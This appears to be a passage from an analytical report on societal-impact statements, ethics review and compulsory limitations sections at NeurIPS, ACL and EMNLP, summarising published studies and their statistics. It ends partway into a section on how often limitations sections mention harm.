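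Authors who answer yes to a checklist question are supposed to say where the paper discusses the issue. For example, *ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025) answers yes to the question on limitations and refers readers to Section 6.

Kashyap and colleagues answered no to the checklist question on societal impact. Their method, ModHiFi, alters a trained neural network without its original training data, either to make it smaller or to make it forget a category of images. They justified the answer by calling the work "foundational research and not tied to any particular applications". The phrase is almost word for word from the guidance printed below the question, so the checklist has supplied standard wording much as the 2020 FAQ did. The answer may well be right under the current rules, but it contains nothing specific to ModHiFi. The paper's introduction mentions practical settings,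 including devices with limited computing power. A short discussion could have covered cheaper deployment as a benefit, or what happens if somebody makes a public model forget a category that it ought to recognise.

Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, also answered no, for a different reason. They propose a statistical test that researchers can repeat as new data arrive without making false positives more likely. In their justification, they say that the introduction mentions a benefit, less "p-hacking" (repeating or adjusting analyses until a result looks significant), and add: "We did not address any negative societal impacts." NeurIPS asks authors who answer no to explain why, but they only report the omission. Their answer is still more candid than the 2020 statements that discussed only benefits.

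The remaining option, "not applicable", means for this question that the work has no societal impact. Researchers can also answer "no" on the grounds that their work is foundational, and in practice the two answers are hard to tell apart. Two theorists with the same opinion of their work could choose different ones, which is another reason not to conclude much from the number of papers giving each answer.

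### What authors wrote once the section was optional

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied the first papers under the new rules. They downloaded the papers from the 2021 proceedings and presented the study in August 2022, before that year's conference, so the caption on their project page that dates the data to NeurIPS 2022 must be a mistake.

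Since authors could put the discussion anywhere, the team wrote software that searched the accepted papers and their PDF supplements for five phrases, including "broader impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text from there to the next heading. It found a passage in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, 90% of accepted papers had included an impact statement that did more than opt out.

To see whether the software had missed anything, the team read twelve of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of societal impact in any of them. The sample was small, and if a fifth of those 1,566 papers had discussed impact in wording the software missed, a random twelve would still include none of them about 7% of the time. Even if a fifth had, fewer than half of all the papers would have discussed their impact.

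The fall from 90% to about a third is unusually good evidence that a rule affects whether papers include statements. The two conferences were only a year apart, ChatGPT did not yet exist, and public concern about AI had not collapsed. When NeurIPS stopped requiring a section, most authors left it out, although they still had to answer a question about harms. It is less clear how much readers lost, because many of the 2020 statements were vague. The studies of the two years also classified different things, so they do not show whether fewer papers named a harm.

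Liu and colleagues then read a random 30% of the passages (231) to see whether authors thought they could do anything about harms and whether they accepted responsibility for trying. The researchers had worked out their categories by reading a larger set together.

Many authors attributed potential harm to causes outside their own work. Thirty-three statements (14%) attributed it to malicious users, who might make deepfakes or spy on people, and 41 (18%) warned about using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose. Some told practitioners to be careful without saying of what, and others left the problem to future research. One paper on clustering (sorting data into groups) acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy issues but expected to add none beyond those already known. Eighteen statements (7.8%) said that theoretical work has no societal impact.

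Some of these disclaimers are fair, since a researcher who finds a better way to represent video cannot control what people do with it. But researchers do control whether they release a model and which groups of people they test it on. Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five (2.2%) described one that the authors had put into practice. One of the five mentioned the environmental harm of training transformers, a type of large neural network, and offered an algorithm that needs less computation as the remedy. The authors would probably have developed a faster algorithm anyway, since efficiency is a standard goal in the field. So even these five are not clear evidence that thinking about impact changed the research.

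The study also found that 84 statements (36%) discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked only about harms that year. Most of these also discussed negative impacts. Two claimed that the benefits would outweigh the harms, and Liu and colleagues wanted evidence for such claims.

Liu and colleagues suspect that writing this kind of passage may be harmful, because an author who explains at length why the harms are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because the study examined texts and not the people who wrote them.

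### The 2021 ethics review

Ethics review applied to far fewer papers than the checklist did. The organisers assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged submission, to comment on it and discuss it with the authors. The 2020 reviewer guidelines had already allowed rejection on ethical grounds, although Liu and colleagues describe it as new in 2021. The change in 2021 made every flagged paper eligible for ethics review, not only those with strong technical reviews. The organisers described the process as "educational, not prohibitive" and wanted authors with weak papers to learn from it as well.

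In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, a fairly critical account by the organisers, Bengio, Raji and colleagues report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). The conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight eventually got in. It rejected one because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which the organisers had at first forgotten to include, added ten flagged papers and one rejection partly on ethical grounds. In the main conference, about as many papers faced serious consequences as in 2020, but only one was rejected, down from four.

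Whether a paper received ethics review depended a good deal on luck. More than one reviewer flagged only eight papers. NeurIPS also ran an experiment that year in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. That is more than the overlap of less than one paper expected by chance, so the flags were not completely random. But a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

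Reviewers mistakenly flagged some papers for badly presented results or for plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as an ethical issue. They also missed papers that they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions by keyword and found papers that generated faces or voices, and papers that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35%, neither ruled one out in about 39%, and they were split on about 26%. They therefore agreed on roughly three-quarters of the papers, compared with about half expected by chance. They disagreed more often, on about 35% of papers, over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. This matters for any rule that asks authors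 to discuss harms, because even reviewers chosen for their expertise could not consistently judge whether a discussion was adequate.

Flagged papers had a lower acceptance rate than submissions overall (16% compared with 25.6%), but this does not show that flags harmed the papers' chances of acceptance. Reviewers may have been more likely to flag papers they already disliked, and authors had seen their technical scores before the ethics reviews arrived.

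### What ethics reviewers asked for, and how authors replied

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. These papers had either been accepted or were among the few rejected ones whose authors had agreed to publish their reviews. Ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the sample leaves out most of the rejected papers that had ethics reviews.

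About 22% of the reviews raised policy issues, such as missing details about approval by an institutional review board. Almost 70% raised broader concerns, including racial bias, surveillance and privacy. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding text, and only six recommended removing anything. About half asked authors to identify or discuss an issue, while 27% asked for steps to reduce harm. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" the concerns but should be able to say how these affected the value of their model.

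A few requests went further and involved changing the research itself. One reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another asked a team to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, a withdrawn dataset. The authors agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it "simply because" an earlier conference paper had, which suggests that they had not considered the dataset's history.

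Sometimes reviewers found that a problem was common across a whole field. One argued that it would be unfair to hold a single group responsible for using well-established but questionable datasets. Another rejected a similar excuse from authors who had pointed out that every other approach also needed a great deal of data. The second reviewer seems to have the better argument, because problems that each paper inherits from the previous one can persist indefinitely without anyone dealing with them. But the review of a single paper is a poor place to settle the matter, and rejecting one team's work for a common practice would be arbitrary.

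Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews, and in every reply they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. They also defended themselves, most often by citing their work's benefits (15 replies) or limiting where it should be used (12). In 11 replies they corrected something the reviewer had said. Some deliberation took place, then, but it was uneven. Authors replied to only 31% of that year's 452 ethics reviews, public and private, and those who expected a rejection had little reason to reply.

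Authors could also promise a change, such as a new paragraph, without making it, because the organisers checked for recommended changes only when acceptance was conditional on them. The study did not compare these promises with the final papers.

Later rules and reviews have kept the same basic structure. In 2022, NeurIPS confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions (NeurIPS, 2022). In four cases the problem was so severe that the ethics chairs advised the conference to reject the paper or to accept it only on conditions. Another 25 cases were serious and two were minor. The guidelines have since become a code of ethics with some outright prohibitions. For example, NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It can also withdraw a paper's publication status if a violation is discovered later.

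### What a reader can find

Every author has to complete the checklist, including those who would never have written about impact voluntarily, and it takes a theorist perhaps a minute. It also records omissions, which would have been easy to overlook when a paper merely lacked a paragraph on impact. Xu and colleagues' answer shows that their paper does not deal with harms, and anyone can now see this because NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the paper.

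But someone who reads only the main text of a paper may find nothing about its consequences. The checklist comes after the references and often after a long appendix, where an engineer or journalist is unlikely to look. The code of ethics lets authors communicate the consequences of their work "via the paper checklist or a separate section", so a sentence in the checklist can replace a discussion.

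Even the expert ethics reviewers in 2021 often had to read the whole paper to judge whether its authors had reflected properly. Bengio and colleagues admitted that the pointers in the checklist "were not enough" and noted that designated sections on negative impact and limitations would make the reviewers' job easier. NeurIPS had required a section on negative impact until that year.

With the change to a checklist, readers probably lost worthwhile discussion from authors who had something to say, and little from the rest. The checklist is a better way to ask everyone about societal impact, though nobody has measured how long authors think before answering. NeurIPS could make the answers more informative with almost no effort by asking about harms and benefits separately, since authors who leave out harms now give the same answer as those who leave out benefits.

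## Optional ethics sections in NLP papers

In 2020, NeurIPS introduced a compulsory impact statement. From 2021, the NLP conferences instead gave authors extra space for an ethics section, which most could omit. Many authors used the section to say that their work raised no concerns, although a voluntary section should be more informative than a compulsory one because authors with nothing to say can leave it out.

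### How rarely authors had mentioned ethics approval

Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, measured how often NLP researchers reported approval from an institutional review board. They searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of NLP publications, for phrases such as "ethics committee", "consent form" and "IRB". Fewer than 0.8% of papers since 2006 contained such a phrase, and fewer than 1.3% of those since 2016. The team read 210 of the matching papers and confirmed that about 94% had obtained approval. The search misses researchers who obtained approval without mentioning it, but Santy and colleagues think such cases are very unlikely.

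About 35% of papers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, mentioned approval. NLP would have a lower rate in any case, because most CHI papers include a user study while much NLP research uses existing text. But even in the ACL 2020 track for new datasets and evaluation methods, only one of 42 papers reported approval.

Santy and colleagues also examined what the approval covered in 58 papers published outside workshops. It was for data collection in 24 papers, annotation in 20 and web scraping in seven. Only one team had sought approval to reuse existing data, and only one for a whole system. This fits the boards' narrow focus on research participants.

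These figures are a baseline for formal approval but not for discussion of harm, because an author can write at length about surveillance without consulting a review board. They also show that mentions of approval were already increasing before any NLP conference had an ethics policy, so some of the later growth in ethics sections might have happened without the extra space.

### How the extra space came about

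Bender (2024), in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*, traces the policy to earlier debates. A 2017 workshop on ethics in NLP led to a regular conference track on the subject. In 2020 the organisers of a German competition asked teams to predict people's intellectual ability and personality from their writing. Other researchers protested, and the organisers changed the title and added a panel discussion but kept the task.

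In March 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted the ACM's code of ethics. EMNLP was the first of its conferences to apply the code to submissions. In the 2020 call for papers, EMNLP's organisers asked for "an explicit discussion" wherever a paper might raise ethical issues and reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. They offered no extra space, so the discussion had to fit into the eight pages of a long paper.

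The ethics chairs were recruited only after technical reviewing had ended. According to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, the committee examined 15 papers, of which six were rejected on ethical grounds and eight were accepted conditionally. Authors had received little warning of what the committee would look for.

The program chairs of NAACL 2021 allowed an ethics section after the eighth page, and the ethics chairs, Emily Bender and Karën Fort, published guidance a month before the submission deadline. ACL adapted the guidance for its own conference that summer. ACL's *Ethics FAQ* gives different advice for different types of research. Researchers presenting a new dataset should explain how they protected privacy and paid annotators. Those presenting an application should say who benefits if it works as intended and who might be harmed if it works, fails or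 is misused, and should consider whether the harm would fall mainly on vulnerable groups. Anyone running very large experiments should estimate the energy used. Researchers who were unsure whether they needed an ethics section were told to include one, even if it was only a few sentences long.

NAACL told reviewers that an ethics section was "not required", but that papers on sensitive data or tasks "will not be accepted" if they did not discuss the ethical issues. ACL's rules were less clear, since its call for papers warned that such papers might be accepted only conditionally, while its FAQ said that they were likely to be rejected. Researchers therefore had a strong reason to write something if they studied sensitive material such as suicide notes, but almost no reason if they were improving a parser.

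### Ethics review at NAACL 2021

The committee's two chairs and 38 reviewers came from 22 countries. Fifteen worked in Europe, ten in the United States or Canada, six in Asia, five in Latin America and four in Africa. Bender and Fort wanted several cultural perspectives, but did not want to leave the extra work to researchers from minorities. To protect the reviewers from possible repercussions, they never assigned anyone a paper from their own country.

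Technical reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 submissions to NAACL's main track (8%) for ethics review, compared with 2.9% of submissions at NeurIPS the same year. The industry and demonstration tracks brought the NAACL total to 156. The chairs removed flags that had no explanation or were mistaken, then assigned each of the remaining 113 papers to two ethics reviewers.

Only 30 of these papers were still likely to be accepted on technical grounds. The NAACL ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 of them as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four. The other 83 papers received advice, but following it could no longer get them into the conference. Bender and Fort wanted the authors to have it anyway because their main aim was to teach. It is unknown whether those authors used the advice in their next submission.

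At NAACL 2021, the program chairs made the final decisions and imposed fewer conditions than the ethics chairs had recommended. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, report that seven papers were conditionally accepted and six of them eventually got in. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they explain that most of the conditions included clarifying how the authors had handled research on human subjects and what their review boards had required. Such clarifications give readers more information about the research without changing the research itself.

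Bender and Fort said that an ethics section could not put right data collection that had violated people's privacy. They thought the field had settled some questions, such as the need to pay crowdworkers fairly and report how the rate was set, but not others, such as when researchers may scrape text from websites. That year the chairs treated reusing an existing scraped dataset more leniently than creating a new one for distribution. This is understandable as a transitional rule, but it favours datasets whose makers faced no ethics review.

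Some researchers objected to this kind of oversight in principle. The dispute centred on a 2019 paper that predicted prison terms from criminal charges in China. One group of critics doubted that an algorithm should have any part in decisions about human freedom. In reply, Dimitrios Tsarapatsanis and Nikolaos Aletras argued in 2021 that academic freedom must count as a value too. They wanted the community to default to the most permissive position on any disputed issue, because NLP researchers around the world hold different values. Bender answers that conferences exist to judge academic quality, and that ethical practice and scientific validity almost never conflict. She defends a conference's right to judge, but does not say whose values it should apply when its members disagree. The objection is much weaker when a conference only asks for a discussion of ethics, since authors with any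 set of values can describe who might be harmed.

Later conferences kept ethics review, with varying results.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers reviewed | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

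ACL's ethics committee collects these figures from each year's chairs, who do not all count in the same way. NAACL's figures of 15 and four, for example, are recommendations, and EMNLP 2021 lists more conditional acceptances than reviewed papers. The table therefore does not reliably show whether review has become stricter.

The ethics review workload was a problem at ACL 2021. In ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), the committee says that 50 of the 247 referrals were errors. Another 110 papers raised such common issues that the committee sent their authors ready-made text. Within a year, reviewers were using the kind of standard wording that critics had expected from authors. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, the ethics section is still not mandatory, and omitting it does not by itself justify an ethics review.

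### What authors wrote at ACL 2021

In *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (2022), Luciana Benotti and Patrick Blackburn searched the 572 long papers of ACL 2021 for headings such as "Ethical Considerations" and "Broader impact statement". They found ethics sections in 90 papers (15.7%) and read all of these sections. They also counted ethics sections at ACL 2022, where 141 of 604 long papers (23.3%) had one, but did not classify their content.

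They recorded whether each ethics section from 2021 mentioned benefits, harms, and harms to vulnerable groups, but did not judge how good the discussion was. The next table gives their results by the country where the first author worked. Its last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many of all the papers had an ethics section that mentioned a harm.

| First author's location | Papers | With a section | Sections naming benefits | Sections naming harms | Sections naming vulnerable groups | Papers with a section naming harms |
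|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 231 | 9% | 86% | 48% | 14% | 4.3% |
| United States | 168 | 25% | 67% | 50% | 21% | 12.5% |
| Europe | 104 | 16% | 76% | 76% | 35% | 12.5% |
| Elsewhere | 69 | 14% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 4.3% |
| All | 572 | 16% | 74% | 52% | 23% | 8.2% |

Only one paper in twelve had an ethics section, and about half of those sections named a harm. European and American papers were about equally likely to have an ethics section that named a harm, because Americans wrote ethics sections more often but named harms in a much smaller share of them. The numbers are small (17 European sections), and other authors may have discussed harms elsewhere in their papers.

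Benotti and Blackburn had fewer findings by research topic, and these covered only ethics sections in papers that had gone through ethics review. Of these 48 papers, 14.6% came from the track on datasets and evaluation, followed by computational social science and information extraction (turning text into structured facts) at 10.4% each. Benotti and Blackburn took this as evidence against the common assumption that NLP applications cause the most ethical problems. But the percentages amount to seven papers for the first track and five for each of the others. They are also shares of the reviewed papers, not of each track, so a large track could lead the list without being unusually risky.

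Ethics sections in papers that had an ethics review named harms in 69% of cases, compared with 43% for papers that had no review, and vulnerable groups in 38% compared with 12%. They were also longer, averaging 46 lines instead of 26. The two groups mentioned benefits about equally often (78% and 72%), presumably because researchers need no encouragement to do so. With 48 reviewed and 42 unreviewed sections, the rates for harms imply that about 51 sections named a harm, but the table in the same paper lists 47. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap of 26 percentage points between the two groups' rates for harms.

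The comparison does not prove that review made authors write about harm, because reviewers flag papers that look risky, and the authors of those papers have more harms to describe from the start. Review probably had some effect, since the committee accepted 28 papers conditionally and checked the revisions. Benotti and Blackburn believe that review may help researchers think more deeply, but doubt that forcing everyone to write an ethics section would be useful. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the submitted and final versions of the same papers.

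### Disclaimers and other obstacles

A fifth of the sections mentioned no benefits, harms or vulnerable groups, and Benotti and Blackburn call these disclaimers. Most of them said that the work carried no risk, that crowdworkers had been paid fairly, or that a review board had approved the study.

The label "disclaimer" covers two rather different kinds of text. A statement such as "This work has no risks" resembles the opt-outs of NeurIPS 2020, except that the section was optional here. A sentence about fair pay reports a fact about the research that the conference had asked for in its guidance. Benotti and Blackburn don't object to disclaimers as such, but they worry that supervisors will teach new doctoral students to write them mechanically, like acknowledgements.

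They had also heard many reasons for not writing a section at all. Some researchers felt unqualified to discuss ethics, or could write technical English but not an essay on benefits and harms. Others thought writing one was a waste of time. One student reported that when they asked a supervisor about it, "he laughed". Theorists often said that their work raised no ethical issues.

Several ACL 2021 papers show that the ethics section of a technical paper can be specific. One team, which had improved a multilingual model by adding information about grammar, admitted that it could not explain why some languages gained more than others. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, who had criticised the datasets that researchers use to measure stereotyping, acknowledged that their criticism might discourage people from testing their models at all. Both points came from knowing the work well and required no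 training in philosophy.

Benotti and Blackburn made three suggestions:

- Organisers should let authors request an ethics review of their own paper.
- Organisers should offer extra time in the recorded talks for comments on ethics, since almost none of the ACL 2021 videos mentioned the subject.
- Researchers should use and add to a public reading list that the association's ethics committee maintains.

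The first would reach authors who want help and reduce the stigma of being flagged, but it would still reach them only after they had finished their experiments.

### The statements of 2022 and 2023

A larger study, *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), covers the two following years. The researchers built EthiCon, a collection of 1,580 ethics statements, mostly from five NLP conferences. They found 480 statements in 3,357 papers from 2022 (14.3%) and 1,100 in 4,691 papers from 2023 (23.4%).

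Both shares may be too low. The software looked for headings that combined a form of "ethics" with a word such as "statement", "considerations" or "concerns", so it would have missed papers that used "Broader Impact" or discussed ethics in their conclusion. Annotators read every extracted passage, which catches false matches, but the published procedure includes no check of papers where the software found nothing. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some. Benotti and Blackburn, who accepted more headings, found sections in 23.3% of the long papers at ACL 2022, compared with EthiCon's 14.3% for that year. The two studies covered different sets of papers, so the gap does not measure the undercount. If more authors adopted the standard heading in 2023, some of the apparent growth comes from changed headings rather than additional sections.

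The team sorted the statements into five classes:

- **Disclaimers**, for example that the authors follow the association's code of ethics.
- **Concerns**, such as bias in a language model.
- **Actions** the authors took to avoid a problem, such as releasing data only to people who sign an agreement.
- **Suggestions** to others on how to use the work responsibly.
- **Miscellaneous** statements, which combine several of these.

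Disclaimers were the most common class in 2023, and over a third of the statements identified no ethical issue. The exact share is uncertain because an appendix lists 576 such statements for 2023, which would be 52% of that year's total. The same number is 36% of the total for both years, which fits "over a third" better. The most common concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language and environmental impact.

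The average statement also became shorter, falling from 194 words to about 142 despite the arrival of ChatGPT. The additional authors may have had less to say, or some material may have moved to the limitations section, which these conferences were making compulsory at the time. The average across all papers, including those without a statement, rose from about 28 words to 33. This increase of about a fifth is much smaller than the growth in the share of papers with a statement.

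### Worries that the statements leave out

Karamolegkou and colleagues then asked 200 people what worried them about language technology. About 59% were regular users and 41% were advanced users or professionals. The respondents answered in their own words before seeing any list, so the researchers did not suggest the topics to them.

Many of the answers raised the same concerns as the papers, especially privacy, bias and misuse. But the public also worried about unemployment, the replacement of humans, and impersonation. Some people feared that users would become dependent on the technology and lose their creativity or critical thinking, and others feared that people would lose control of it. About a quarter of the non-professionals mentioned unemployment, compared with only ten of the 1,580 ethics statements (0.6%).

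The survey is not a reliable measure of public opinion. The team recruited people through social media and mailing lists, most of them between 20 and 40, and did not record where they lived. The comparison is also a little unfair to authors. The survey asked about the whole technology, but an ethics section concerns one piece of research, so someone who improves a grammar checker need not discuss whether machines will become conscious.

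The omission of unemployment is harder to excuse, because machine translation and automatic summarisation do work that people are paid for. The omission may partly reflect the guidance, since ACL's FAQ has specific questions on bias, misuse, privacy and energy but none on jobs.

### Whether more sections mean more discussion of harm

The published counts show growth in ethics sections, but they do not establish that NLP researchers now discuss harm more. At ACL 2021, 8.2% of long papers had a section that named a harm, and these made up 52% of the sections. More papers had sections in 2022, so the figure would have stayed at 8.2% if the share of sections naming a harm had fallen to 35%. Nobody classified the 2022 sections in the same way, so it is not known whether this happened.

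EthiCon leaves a similar gap. If 36% of statements identified no issue in each year, the share of papers that named a concern rose from about 9% to 15%. If all 576 statements that identified no issue came from 2023, only 11% of that year's papers named a concern, and the 2022 share could have been as high as 14%, so there may have been no rise. An increase seems more likely, since the share of statements naming a concern would have to fall steeply to offset so many additional statements. But large language models probably account for part of the increase. Karamolegkou and colleagues link a rise in concern about misinformation to the wider availability of these models.

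Naming a concern is also a low standard. The annotators counted general remarks about NLP even when the authors did not connect them to their own work, so a sentence noting that language models can be biased would qualify in a paper on any subject. Using language models as annotators lowers the standard further. When the team gave four models a statement whose authors foresaw no significant harm and said they protected privacy, three listed privacy as a concern.

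Security research is a more demanding test, because it often describes how to attack a system and the potential for harm is plain. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 security papers published at NLP venues between 2019 and 2024. It counted discussion of ethics anywhere in a paper, not only in a dedicated section, and still found none in 41 of them. Only 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work. Some authors said that their research carried no risk, particularly when they were proposing a defence, but one team pointed out that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

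Lent and colleagues' sample includes papers from before the extra space existed, and they do not compare the two periods, so their study cannot show what difference the space made. It does show that offering space for a discussion is not enough to make authors write one, even when the risk is obvious. Asking them directly is not enough either. Jinnath and Zhao found that 53% of main-track authors at EMNLP 2025 did not report discussing potential risks when they filled in the conference's checklist.

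Lent and colleagues also checked whether the papers reported telling a product's maker about a flaw before publication, as security researchers normally do to give the company time to fix it. None of the 80 papers reported doing so. Many had attacked old or home-made models, for which there may have been nobody useful to tell, but some had attacked current commercial ones. A few teams designed their experiments in ways that reduced the risk. One team studying how attackers might extract private data from a model planted invented personal details in the training text, so that the attack would not expose real people.

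## The compulsory limitations section at ACL and EMNLP

The NLP conferences left ethics sections optional but began to require limitations sections in 2022. Limitations sections had previously been optional at the same conferences, so the change is the clearest test so far of the effect of making a section compulsory.

### The rule

EMNLP introduced the requirement in the call for papers for its December 2022 conference. The section had to come just before the references and did not count towards the page limit. Organisers would automatically reject any paper without one. According to ACL's *2022Q3 Reports* (2022), that conference received more than 4,300 direct submissions, so the rule affected thousands of researchers. ACL adopted the requirement for 2023. ACL Rolling Review kept the section optional until December 2023. It now also forbids new methods, analysis or results there, which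 stops authors from using the section as extra pages.

ACL's *Main Conference* (2022), the call for papers for ACL 2023, required a limitations section but only encouraged an ethics statement. Both went at the end of the paper and were exempt from the page limit. That year, 98.9% of accepted ACL papers had a limitations section, whereas only 23.4% of the 2023 papers in the EthiCon study had an ethics statement. Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section when it was optional, so even if limitations are easier to write about than ethics, that does not explain the gap.

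### Limitations and harms

Limitations and harms only partly overlap. A program that writes convincing fake reviews in every language may have few limitations, and it is harmful because it works well. Sometimes one sentence covers both, as in an NLP paper that used a standard model of pronunciation and acknowledged that this might disadvantage people who pronounce words differently.

ACL gave authors examples of good limitations that were all technical, such as difficulty with long texts or a need for expensive hardware. But it asked reviewers not to penalise authors for thinking through limitations "in ethical or any other aspect". Authors could therefore write about harm in the limitations section, but the rule did not require it.

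### How a language model sorted 16,067 sections

In September 2026, Thaeprasit and colleagues, of Google and Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, published an analysis of limitations sections from 7,052 ACL and 9,015 EMNLP papers dating from 2020 to 2025. They had a language model label the sections using a codebook, a list of labels, or codes, with a definition of each.

To start the codebook, the team had a model label 50 limitations sections from ACL 2024. These came from *BAGELS* (2025), a dataset that combines the limitations authors report with those reviewers identify. The team then matched the labels to an existing classification of limitations in AI research, which produced 18 codes for limitations and seven for other content in these sections, such as plans for future work.

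Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each section into sentences or clauses, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then assigned the codes. The second model received the definitions along with examples that the researchers had coded themselves, and it had to write out its reasoning before choosing a code. If no code fitted, it could propose a new one.

The researchers did this in four rounds, one for the papers from 2020 to 2022 and one for each later year. After each round, the model grouped similar proposals and recommended adding a new code, widening the definition of an existing one, merging the proposal into an existing code or rejecting it. The researchers made the final decisions and used the updated codebook in the next round. They ended with 40 codes for limitations and ten for other content.

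To test the coding, two or three of the researchers labelled each of 150 sections independently and then settled their disagreements. About 83% of the model's codes matched this consensus, and the model found about 81% of the codes in the consensus. When the team treated the model as one more annotator, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, hardly changed (0.647, compared with 0.644 for the researchers alone), so the model's codes differed from the researchers' codes about as much as the researchers' codes differed from one another.

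It was less good at identifying new kinds of limitation. Of those the researchers had found, it labelled 61% as new, put 35% under an acceptable existing code and missed the rest. Its agreement with the consensus also varied by code. It was 0.717 for limits of scope but only 0.494 for constraints of the method, so trends in the latter are less certain.

### What the requirement changed

The rule immediately raised the share of papers with a limitations section from under 10% to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, and the share reached 100% at EMNLP 2025. A gradual change in attitudes could hardly have caused such a sudden jump. ChatGPT cannot have caused it either, because authors had to submit their final versions for EMNLP 2022 by 21 October, more than five weeks before ChatGPT was released.

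Compliance was not quite complete at first. Between EMNLP 2022 and EMNLP 2025, the two conferences accepted 95 papers without the required section, despite the threat of automatic rejection. Fifty of these discussed limitations elsewhere, but Thaeprasit and colleagues found no such discussion in the other 45. The study covers only accepted papers, so it does not show how many were rejected for omitting the section.

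Disclosure of limitations probably grew less than these percentages suggest. Before the rule, authors might have described weaknesses in the discussion or conclusion, sections the team did not examine. Some of what now appears under "Limitations" may have moved from there, especially as the new section was exempt from the page limit.

The next table shows the length of the limitations sections and how many kinds of limitation each contained on average. The section was compulsory at EMNLP from 2022 and at ACL from 2023.

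| Year | ACL: median words | ACL: kinds of limitation | EMNLP: median words | EMNLP: kinds of limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 142 | 1.63 | 152.5 | 1.90 |
| 2021 | 191 | 2.44 | 150.5 | 1.70 |
| 2022 | 171.5 | 2.47 | 138 | 2.49 |
| 2023 | 138 | 2.89 | 146 | 2.89 |
| 2024 | 139 | 2.91 | 150 | 2.93 |
| 2025 | 139 | 2.89 | 139 | 3.02 |

The median length of the section fell when it became compulsory and has since stayed close to 140 words. The average number of kinds of limitation rose from 1.63 at ACL 2020 to 3.02 at EMNLP 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues conclude that authors now fit more kinds of limitation into roughly the same space.

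The rule probably did not cause this increase. At ACL, most of it came between 2020 and 2021, when the section was still voluntary. The next clear rise, from about 2.5 in 2022 to 2.89 in 2023, coincided with a change in the codebook. The model began the 2020–2022 round with 18 limitation codes and the 2023 round with 37. With the longer list, it could count two limitations where it might previously have counted one. It could propose new codes in the first round, which reduces the problem, but the published procedure does not include recoding the earlier papers with the longer list.

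ACL 2022 and EMNLP 2022 are fairer to compare, because the team coded both in the same round and both sets of papers were finished before ChatGPT's release. Voluntary sections at ACL covered 2.47 kinds of limitation on average, and compulsory ones at EMNLP covered 2.49, with a median length about a fifth shorter. This is encouraging, because sections written only to meet a requirement could have covered fewer. Voluntary sections at EMNLP 2021 averaged only 1.70, but the 2021 figures for both conferences together come from fewer than 100 sections.

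### The limitations that authors choose

The share of limitations sections that mention a limit of scope, meaning something the study left out, rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Constraints of the method itself, such as an assumption that authors cannot drop without redesigning the approach, became less common after 2021. Limits of scope overtook them almost exactly when EMNLP 2022 took place.

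Many limits of scope concern the size or type of model. Only one section from 2020 mentioned such a limit, compared with 1,097 (17.5%) in 2025. The increase is probably due to large language models, because many university groups cannot afford to test the biggest ones. Papers written entirely at large companies reported limits of scope somewhat less often than papers with no large-company authors (56.6% compared with 63.6%), which fits this explanation.

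Other limitations concern the languages studied. ACL had warned authors that just mentioning English-only results "probably does not reflect what we expect". It preferred an explanation, such as that the method works mostly for languages whose words change little in form. The share of sections that said the study was limited to particular languages barely changed, from 13.1% in 2022 to 13.2% in 2025.

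Limits of scope may also be the safest limitations to admit. ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines say that requests for extra experiments usually belong under suggestions, not reasons to reject. An author can therefore admit to testing only small models at little risk, while admitting a flaw in the method might lead to rejection. This would explain part of the trend, although nobody has tested it.

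Researchers in different areas of NLP reported broadly similar limitations. Of 1,160 combinations of research area and limitation, only 32 differed significantly from the field's average. Standard wording could explain this similarity, but many of the limitations are so rare that the test would have detected only very large differences.

### How often the sections mention harm

Six of the codes concern possible harm to people or the environment. These are their totals for the whole period.

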